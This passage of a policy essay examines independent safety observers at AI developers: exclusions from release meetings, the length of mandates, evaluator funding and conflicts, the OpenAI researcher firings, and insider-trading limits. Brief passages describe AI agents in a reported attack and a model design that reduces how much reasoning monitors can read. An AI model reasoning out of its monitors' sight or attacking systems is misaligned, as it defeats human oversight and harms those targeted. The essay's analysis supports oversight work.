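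FDA staff mostly stay out too. The draft lists FDA representatives among those who may attend open sessions, but not closed ones. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), which the draft has not yet replaced (Advarra, *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*), explains why. FDA staff have to evaluate requests to change a trial, so the agency generally keeps them from seeing interim results that could influence them. It may become more involved in rare cases, when a serious safety concern needs immediate attention, but even then it prefers to pass what it knows to the committee. It can request the committee's records once the trial is over.

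This is a respectable argument for keeping an official out of a release meeting if that official will later have to rule on the release. But when FDA staff stay out of a closed session, independent experts still look at the evidence, whereas when an observer leaves a release meeting, usually only the company's own people remain.

The German rule would be easier to adopt. Under it, an engineer's manager could step out while the engineer explains her doubts about a model's safeguards to the observer and a director.

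### A release meeting, item by item

Suppose an AI developer holds a two-hour meeting to decide whether to release a model, and its agreement with the observer copies NVCA's grounds for exclusion.

| Item | Minutes | Ground the company could use | Who should leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 35 | Trade secrets or highly confidential information | Nobody |
| Staff objections | 20 | Highly confidential information, at a stretch | The objectors' managers, for part of the item |
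| Legal advice | 25 | Privilege | The observer, for the advice only |
| A rival's launch date | 10 | Competitive harm, and perhaps a conflict of interest | Nobody, if the observer has no ties to the rival |
| The decision | 30 | None that is convincing | Nobody |

If the company excluded the observer from the discussions of the test results, the legal advice and the launch date, she would be in the room for 50 of the meeting's 120 minutes, but the company could still truthfully report that she had attended.

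The head of testing begins by reporting that the model broke into 2 of 12 simulated computer networks with its safeguards on. The company may not want to reveal how it built the simulation, and the observer can do without the code. But she will struggle to follow the rest of the meeting unless she hears the result, the number of attempts and any problems with the test.

An engineer objects that the team tested the safeguards only in English. Her manager, who has promised the sales department a launch date, is outside while she explains. When he comes back to answer the objection, a director puts it to him without naming her. In a small team he may well guess who raised it, so this protects her only partly.

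The observer leaves when the company's chief lawyer starts to explain who might sue if a customer used the model to attack a hospital. While giving this advice, the lawyer mentions that 4 of the 12 test runs crashed and that the team counted them as failed attacks. The model therefore succeeded in 2 of the 8 runs that finished, or 25%, instead of the 17% in the report. This fact about the test has nothing to do with privilege, so the chair should repeat it when the observer returns, and the head of testing should explain why it wasn't in the report.

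Next, the head of sales announces that a competitor will launch on 3 March. The developer could release its own model on 1 March, but testing the safeguards in other languages would delay the release until 22 March. The company has a plausible reason to ask the observer to leave, because her organisation also works with the competitor and even her expression might reveal whether the date is right.

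Before they heard the date, several executives wanted the extra tests. When the observer comes back for the decision, nobody argues for them. The chief executive says that the safeguards are good enough and the remaining uncertainty is acceptable, and may believe it. The observer will accurately note that the executives heard the results and an objection, then gave technical reasons for going ahead. But her note will leave out the date, which was the main reason they accepted the risk.

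An observer who has to leave whenever the subject is commercially sensitive will tend to miss the commercial pressure that is most important to see. At Anthropic, an observer who left whenever executives discussed rivals also wouldn't be able to tell whether a marginal risk argument, which concerns what rivals would do anyway, had influenced a decision enough to require approval from the board and the Trust.

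The observer needs to know that a rival's timing came up and whether it changed anyone's mind about the extra tests, but she doesn't need to write down the date.

Nobody should leave while the decision is being made. The chair could begin by asking whether anything people heard in the observer's absence had affected their views. Executives influenced by the launch date would have to say so in general terms. Executives should say only that they took legal advice and on what subject, because repeating the advice in front of the observer could waive privilege.

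### Who rules on a disputed exclusion?

The company and the observer's organisation could agree on a neutral person to decide, such as a retired judge. The ruling would have to be quick, because a release meeting can't wait three weeks for it, and if the observer stays outside until it comes, the company wins every dispute by default. The chair could move a disputed item to just before the release decision and telephone the neutral person for an answer within the hour. In a dispute over privilege, the company could not safely tell the neutral person what the lawyer said, so the neutral person would have to rule from a description of the subject and of who was present. American litigants have to provide similar descriptions when they withhold privileged documents from each other.

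For commercial secrets, it would be better to let a cleared observer stay, one who accepts stricter secrecy and does no work for competitors. American courts do something similar in lawsuits between rivals, where outside lawyers may see the other side's trade secrets if they don't share them with their own clients. In the invented meeting, the cleared observer would hear the launch date but report only that a rival's timing had changed the executives' minds. She would still have to leave for the legal advice, since clearance doesn't make her part of the client. It may also be hard to find people who understand the tests and have no ties to another developer.

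A summary of what the observer missed is quick and easy to produce, but the company writes it, so it has the same weakness as minutes. The chair could make it more reliable by reading it aloud to everyone who was in the room. If it left out something important, anyone who noticed would have to stay silent for the omission to stand, which is at least a little harder than never seeing the summary.

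A company could also log each exclusion, with its length, its ground and the name of the person who asked for it, and publish the totals every quarter. The log doesn't recover the missing information, but it may reveal a pattern. Suppose that a developer holds 40 safety decision meetings in a year and excludes the observer from part of 10 of them on competitive grounds. In 8 of the 40, the executives went ahead despite an open concern. If the exclusions had nothing to do with open concerns, about 2 of the 10 would fall in those 8 meetings. Suppose the log shows 6. The chance of at least that many by coincidence is

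[C(8, 6) × C(32, 4) + C(8, 7) × C(32, 3) + C(8, 8) × C(32, 2)] / C(40, 10) ≈ 0.0012,

or about 1 in 800. The company may have an innocent explanation, since hard decisions probably involve more commercial argument. But without the log, nobody would have known to ask for one.

The observer should also be free to object to exclusions in public, as METR can to Anthropic's redactions.

Of these remedies, a cleared observer would help most in the invented meeting, because the information that changed the decision was commercial. For legal advice, a short absence and an entry in the log are probably the best option until the law changes. A neutral person would help mainly because a company that expects to lose will ask for fewer exclusions.

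### How long should attendance last?

Under NVCA's model agreement, an investor's right to an observer ends just before the company first sells shares to the public. After that, investors rely on the company's public filings. This would be a poor rule for a safety observer, because a listed developer's accounts won't show what its executives said about a biological test. Anthropic, which has filed for a stock market listing, may also face more pressure from shareholders once it is listed. An observer at a listed company would have to accept the usual ban on trading on inside information, but would not have to leave.

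There are good reasons to end attendance at some point. Attending could take 80 of an observer's working days each year, and the few people who can do this work might be more useful at a developer that nobody is watching. Observers may become too close to the staff, as some examiners did at the New York Fed. If employees never get used to the observer and voice their doubts only outside the meetings, the meetings get worse and the observer learns little.

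The main argument against ending an observer's role is that the risk returns with every model. An observer may have watched a company handle three modest releases carefully, but the fourth model could be far more capable, and the executives could be under more pressure to release it. The earlier meetings show only that the company can follow its procedure when it has little to lose by doing so.

| Arrangement | What ends it | Best use | Main weakness |
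|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | A date | Trying out an observer | The company can delay an awkward decision until the observer has gone |
| Completed task | A finding that the work is done | Checking the remedy after an incident | Somebody has to make that finding, and it may not hold for the next model |
| Renewable mandate | A decision not to renew | Regular releases | An observer who wants to stay may go easy on whoever renews it |
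| Permanent presence | A change to the agreement or the law | Developers whose every new model could be dangerous | Cost and familiarity |

The OpenAI pilots whose length is public have fixed terms of six weeks and four months, and the monitor at Apple served two years. A fixed term is easy to enforce, but everyone knows when it will end, so a company could delay decisions until the observer leaves. The agreement could discourage this by extending the term until executives have decided on every model already in testing.

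Drug-trial committees are closer to the second arrangement. A committee usually oversees one trial and finishes when the trial ends, although FDA reports that some now oversee a product's whole development programme. A developer's models are more like such a programme than a single trial, because staff build each model on what they learned from earlier ones and reuse many safeguards. If an observer's task ends with each release, somebody will have to negotiate a new agreement before the next one, when the company may be in more of a hurry.

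If both sides have to sign to renew a mandate, as in the illustrative mandate with its 12-month expiry, the company can end the observer's attendance by doing nothing. That may be acceptable for a voluntary trial. In a longer-term arrangement, attendance should continue unless somebody outside management agrees to end it. A regulator would be the most independent choice. Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's safety committee could take on this role sooner, though both are part of their companies' own governance.

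The right to attend can be permanent while the individual observers, and ideally their organisations, change. Attendance can also vary with the risk. After a year without problems, the observer might attend a random quarter of the meetings, then return to all of them after a serious incident or when a new model approaches a dangerous capability threshold. The random visits would still be important because the company's own staff help judge whether a model is near a threshold, and therefore whether the observer returns to every meeting.

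### When the company says the job is done

People who check a drug trial's results often enough will eventually see a benefit that isn't there. The FDA's draft therefore recommends deciding in advance when a trial can be stopped early. A similar problem arises if a company can declare an observer's purpose served at any time, because it can wait until things are going well and then end the observer's role.

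Imagine that a developer departs from its procedure in one meeting in ten, on average, and holds ten meetings a quarter. The observer attends all of them and notices every departure. The chance of a quarter without any departures is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the company may end attendance after the first clean quarter, the chance that the observer has gone by the end of the year is

1 − (1 − 0.35)⁴ ≈ 0.82.

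If the company had to wait for a clean year of 40 meetings, its chance of passing would be only 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, even though it behaves equally badly in both cases. An agreement should therefore fix the length of the test before attendance begins and bar either side from shortening it after a good quarter.

Whoever ends an observer's attendance should have to explain why. The FDA's draft recommends that a monitoring committee's charter include a procedure for telling the agency if the sponsor disbands the committee, and why. The rules are stricter for American listed companies that change auditors. They must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the old auditor over the accounts. They must also ask the old auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with their account of events, and file the letter publicly. If an observer had the same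 right of reply, a company could still dismiss her by claiming that her work was finished, but she could publicly contradict it.

Sometimes the observer should choose to leave. If the company regularly sends her out before executives discuss difficult subjects, her attendance mainly helps it claim that somebody is watching. She should be free to resign and publish the log of her exclusions. However, she can resign only once, and afterwards nobody from outside will be in the room, so it would usually be better to warn the directors first and give them 30 days to change the practice.

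## Where do commercial interests and the observer's role conflict?

A developer that admits an observer to a release meeting also hopes to sell the model under discussion. Rivals and investors would pay well for some of what people say there. The observer's organisation also needs income, and it wants the developer to invite it back.

### Who controls the report

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the companies' private talks with evaluators, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators, and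 a week later it announced that it could not veto METR's findings.

Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said that it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The account of the companies' earlier position depends on anonymous sources, though Anthropic's answer doesn't rule out that they are right about some of its talks.

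A developer's right to redact an observer's report can be almost as strong as a right to approve it if the contract defines "confidential" broadly. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator can be barred from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly use such clauses with the firms they hire, but an observer bound by one would need permission to publish almost anything heard in a safety decision meeting.

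The companies also worried that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, the parties discussed having employees watch embedded teams work, and stopping anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests similar precautions, along with limits on what evaluators can take off-site and a cooling-off period before they can take certain other work. But an engineer is unlikely to confide in an evaluator whose minder is listening, and a long cooling-off period would discourage some of the few people qualified to do the job.

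The fear of leaks is reasonable. Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal* reports that OpenAI found a "sophisticated recording device" in one of its conference rooms, and that the FBI arrested an engineer over it. A company that has just found a bug in a meeting room will naturally be careful about who sits in on its meetings. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may also worry about an evaluator uncovering something improper. Strict confidentiality terms protect against both risks, so an outsider can't tell from the contract which one the company had in mind.

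### When a trade secret is also evidence of risk

Some information is valuable to a rival for the same reason that it matters to safety. OpenAI's Astra is an example. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Staff and automated monitors can read it to check whether a model is planning something harmful. Much of what investigators learned about the Hugging Face attack came from the agents' written reasoning.

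Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains how a change in Astra's design may weaken this check. A language model normally passes information through a series of layers, writes a token (a word or part of one), and starts again. Astra uses recurrent depth, which returns information from a later layer to an earlier one, so the model can use the same layers twice before writing a token. A model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 while needing less memory, but it can also do more of its thinking without writing it down.

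A competitor would like to know exactly how OpenAI made this work, because the method could make a model cheaper to run. An observer would need some of the same information. Suppose executives approve a release, arguing that a monitor reads the model's reasoning and would notice any sabotage. To judge this argument, the observer has to know how much reasoning the model can do that the monitor can't read, which depends on the model's design. The system card, the safety document OpenAI published with Astra, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

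The observer may not need to see the whole design, however. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told critics that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That figure helps outsiders assess the risk without telling a rival how to build the model. But someone independent would have to see the design to check the figure. Anthropic usually doesn't share model architecture with METR, so METR's team there would often have to take such a figure on trust.

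### Three conditions for independence

On 18 September, the day Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter calling for such evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, or have other significant commercial business with it, and that the evaluator should not accept any payment or reward "contingent on the evaluator's findings". Reuters reports that the letter also asks for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, and that it had more than 200 signatures by mid-October.

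The letter's conditions, as AFP quotes them, forbid payment that depends on an evaluation's result, but they do not forbid a developer to pay for an evaluation. The table applies these conditions to the arrangements whose funding or business ties have drawn attention.

| Arrangement | Owned or governed by a frontier developer? | Other significant business with one? | Payment contingent on findings? |
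|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture and Faculty at Anthropic | No | Yes, a joint business group with Anthropic | None reported; Anthropic pays directly |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not governed by one, but Anthropic has invested in it | Probably, since it wants to sell its technology to several developers | None reported |
| METR at Anthropic and OpenAI | No | None reported | No; METR says it takes no money from AI companies |
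| Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI | None reported | None reported | None reported |

Accenture fails the second condition on any ordinary reading. Tom's Guide points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture helps large companies adopt AI, so a damaging report on Claude could make Accenture's services harder to sell.

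The direct payment is probably a smaller problem. Even if Accenture received the whole $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest in safety over five years, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. The money would matter much more to the managers at Faculty who run the project. Anthropic says that it is paying directly because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", but it gave no date for the change.

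Goodfire, the interpretability company, has ties to both rivals. ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese account of a report in The Information, says that in the summer of 2026 a senior OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial deal with it. OpenAI was then investigating incidents involving its models and wanted Goodfire's technology to understand them better. Altman took part in the discussions, which ended without an agreement because Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers.

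SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that investors had valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February, so a sale at $5 billion would have quadrupled that valuation. If the owners still hope for such an offer, they have a strong financial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, according to ITHome, so OpenAI's main competitor owns part of a company now working inside OpenAI, though the stake is probably too small to give Anthropic any control. Goodfire's refusal to sell counts in its favour. Its conflicts matter less while it mainly helps OpenAI's researchers, but they would matter a great deal if OpenAI asked it to report on a release decision.

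OpenAI has also held talks about buying Trail of Bits, a well-known security auditor, according to Protos, again citing The Information. If OpenAI owned Trail of Bits, the firm would fail the letter's first condition as an evaluator of OpenAI. The purchase would also leave other developers with one fewer independent firm to hire.

METR meets all three of the letter's conditions but still has critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, AFP reports. That addresses the most obvious conflict, but neither the reply nor the letter's conditions cover friendships, or a donor who holds Anthropic shares without working there. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions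 that do include recusal, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Under a recusal rule, a METR researcher whose close friend had trained a model would leave its assessment to a colleague.

### Unpaid evaluators still need access

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money may still soften its reports to be invited back. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, and METR says it took no payment from OpenAI for the work. According to Reuters, the two groups said that a wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and told readers that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their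 conclusions had been removed.

The evaluators disclosed this themselves, which makes it stronger evidence of the problem than a critic's suspicion, but it doesn't show that they hid anything important. CNBC (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who asks whether an auditor's business will "dry up" after an unfavourable report. A non-profit such as METR may have less revenue to lose, but it couldn't do its embedded work if developers stopped admitting it.

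Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the developer controls the terms of an evaluation whether it pays for it or only agrees to it. Some of them run organisations that work on AI evaluation, so they have a stake in how the field is funded. Still, METR and Redwood's experience supports their point.

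### Four sources of money

Developers can pay evaluators quickly, and it is fair that they bear the cost because they created the risks. But when the developer also chooses whom to pay, an evaluator who expects to compete for the next contract has a reason to be lenient, even if the current one pays a fixed fee.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much it can matter when observers depend on the companies they check for their income. Industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central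 pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Later it also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those under the old system to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

The regulator changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from pooled payment. A second engineer can also check a chimney reading by measuring again, whereas two experts may honestly disagree about whether executives dealt properly with a doubt. But the result is a good reason not to let the developer both choose and pay the evaluator.

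Several developers could pay into a pool, and an independent body could assign evaluators paid from it. A voluntary pool would be fragile because if Anthropic and OpenAI supplied 80% of the money, either could threaten to leave after a bad report. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. The US agencies that supervise national banks and nuclear plants already fund themselves largely through fees on the companies they oversee. Those fees did not prevent regulatory capture, but a bank could not stop paying because it disliked its examiner.

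Philanthropy pays for much of the best-known work. According to CNBC, METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Donors can act without waiting for Congress, and their support lets METR refuse developers' money. But the field depends on rather few donors. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them in-house. The evaluators' funding came mostly from a small group of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources. If one large donor stopped giving, several evaluators could run short of money at once.

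Audits can also be free to the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an auditing organisation led by Miles Brundage, took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. This works for a single audit, but somebody has to pay an observer who attends meetings for years.

A government could pay evaluators from taxes, which would make them independent of developers but vulnerable to budget cuts and changes of president. It could also license them and leave payment to the market. California moved towards this in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813. Kalkar and colleagues explain that organisations can earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to use one. A developer could therefore choose whichever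 designated organisation it expected to be easiest to satisfy.

Andrew Freedman, who leads the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Freedman is not neutral, since Fathom promoted licensing evaluators and helped draft language for the FRONTIER Act, but the incentive he describes is real. Licensing helps only if the agency can recognise a lenient evaluator and is willing to act.

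The best long-term arrangement looks like a compulsory levy, with someone other than the developer choosing the evaluator. Until a law creates one, philanthropic funding is probably safer than direct payment by the developer when an observer has to report on executives' decisions. Direct payment is easier to accept for technical testing that another organisation can repeat.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

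Around the start of October, OpenAI fired safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the firings. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack and has since joined its staff. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

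Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation, and wrote that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing intellectual property, and says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal from which he had removed company secrets. Both men believe the real reason was their campaign inside OpenAI to keep models' reasoning readable.

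Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company didn't have a problem with the access itself.

OpenAI says its investigation found that all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason it fired them. OpenAI has not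 published its evidence, and says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to the press.

The public record isn't enough to determine who is right. Understanding AI observes that OpenAI would have strong reasons to deny retaliation if it had retaliated. Employees who had mishandled secrets would also have reasons to deny it. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns, though this account is second-hand and Korbak is in dispute with the company.

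Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. Having observers attend meetings would reduce the need for these rules. When an engineer answers an observer's question in front of her managers, the company can hardly claim later that the contact was unauthorised. For private conversations, she would still need a channel that the company had approved in writing.

### Microsoft's seat at OpenAI

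OpenAI's board has had an observer with a large commercial interest. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the company but had no formal say in how it was run when the board fired Altman in November 2023. After he returned, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer role on the board, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* recounts.

Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024. It wrote in a letter that it could step aside because it was satisfied with how OpenAI had rebuilt its board, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. The month before, CNBC had confirmed that US competition authorities were preparing to investigate OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft did not give this as a reason in the letter, as CNBC describes it, so the timing at most suggests a connection.

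Microsoft's conflict of interest was clear without an investigation. It supplied OpenAI's computing power, sold products built on OpenAI's models and developed competing ones. A few weeks after giving up its observer seat on the board, Microsoft listed OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report. If the board had discussed delaying a model, Microsoft's observer would have heard news that could hurt one part of Microsoft's business and help another.

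Commercial firms need more scrutiny than a non-profit evaluator with no products, which has fewer reasons to care when a model comes out. In October, NDTV carried a report that Anthropic was in talks about evaluation with Hugging Face, which hosts models from many companies. Before a firm like that sends someone to a release meeting, the firm and the developer should both ask what the firm's business could gain from the release date.

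### Hearing of a delay before a share sale

Anthropic has filed for a stock market listing, and investors expect OpenAI to seek one too. An observer at either company could easily learn something that affects the value of its shares.

Suppose executives decide on 3 November to postpone their next model until February because its safeguards failed, and the company plans to sell shares in December. If the model would have earned $1 billion a month, a three-month delay costs about $3 billion in sales. The information may matter to investors even before the executives decide, when the delay is only a possibility. American courts consider both how likely an event is and how large its effect would be. A 40% chance of losing $3 billion is an expected loss of $1.2 billion, which an investor would probably want to know about.

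The observer can't buy or sell shares based on this news, or pass it to somebody who might. In 1997 the US Supreme Court confirmed that a person commits fraud by trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, even if they don't work for the company whose shares they trade. Agreeing to keep information confidential can create such a duty. The rules also cover private sales, so they apply before the company is listed, when employees and early investors may be selling their shares.

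Shares in other companies can be a problem too. In 2024 a jury in San Francisco found a biotechnology executive liable for insider trading because he had used news about his own employer to bet on a similar company. An observer who heard about the November delay might guess that a chip supplier would lose orders or that a rival would gain customers. The simplest protection is for observers to hold no individual shares in AI developers, their suppliers or their main partners, and for their organisation to check that they don't.

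A ban on trading doesn't stop an observer from publishing a safety finding. If METR releases a report to everyone at once, no investor gets an advantage. But the company's lawyers may ask METR to wait until after a share sale, when buyers can no longer use the warning. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. If the agreement fixed those dates well in advance, neither side could time a report to help or damage a sale.

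The observer's duty of confidentiality also has a limit. If the company tells investors in December that the model is on schedule, the observer knows that the statement may be false. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share markets, forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to it. The observer should take legal advice, but could report the statement to the Commission without the company's permission.

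### Getting credit for an observer who sees little

The conflicts described so far give developers reasons to keep observers out, but a developer may also want an observer for the sake of appearances. Altman said in November that an outside opinion on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable", Boise State Public Radio reports. Customers, investors and legislators may be reassured to hear that independent experts are working inside the company, and few of them will read the terms of the arrangement.

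According to thezvi, OpenAI presents its four pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. OpenAI may be right, because the Accord requires so little. But the pilots fall well short of the access Altman promised in September, and a headline about embedded assessors makes that easy to miss.

A short calculation shows how much credit a developer can gain this way. Suppose that people think there is a 20% chance that a developer's safety decisions have a serious flaw. An observer with wide access would find the flaw, if it exists, 80% of the time. One with narrow access would find it 10% of the time. Neither ever reports a flaw that isn't there. If the observer with wide access finds nothing, the chance that there is a flaw falls to

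(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05.

If the observer with narrow access finds nothing, it falls only to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18.

A clean report from the second observer should therefore barely change anyone's mind. But if the public hears only that "independent experts found no serious problem", people may react as though the chance of one had fallen to 5%. A developer with something to hide would get the same headline from either observer, but with the second it would run only an eighth of the risk of being caught.

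*why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer connected with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. A company ought to show that its model is safe, but it can instead wait for outsiders to show that the model is dangerous, using whatever access the company has given them. This criticism is fair when a company treats an evaluator's silence as approval, but weaker when the evaluator can say publicly what it wasn't allowed to see, as Apollo and Transluce can at OpenAI.

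Competition between developers also limits how much credit a company can get for narrow access. OpenAI might have received more praise for its pilots if it had announced them before Anthropic admitted METR. But this pressure depends on at least one large developer granting generous access and on journalists reading the terms.

The observer's organisation could also require the company to submit to it any public statement that mentions the observer, and to include in the statement the number of meetings held, the number the observer attended and the number from which the company excluded the observer. A developer could then not publicise its observer without disclosing how limited the observer's access was. The rules on selling shares may also discourage misleading claims. A company that quotes an outside expert's report in an American prospectus generally needs the expert's written consent,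 and the expert can be liable if the quoted part is misleading, so an observer who had attended only 3 of 40 meetings would have good reason to refuse.
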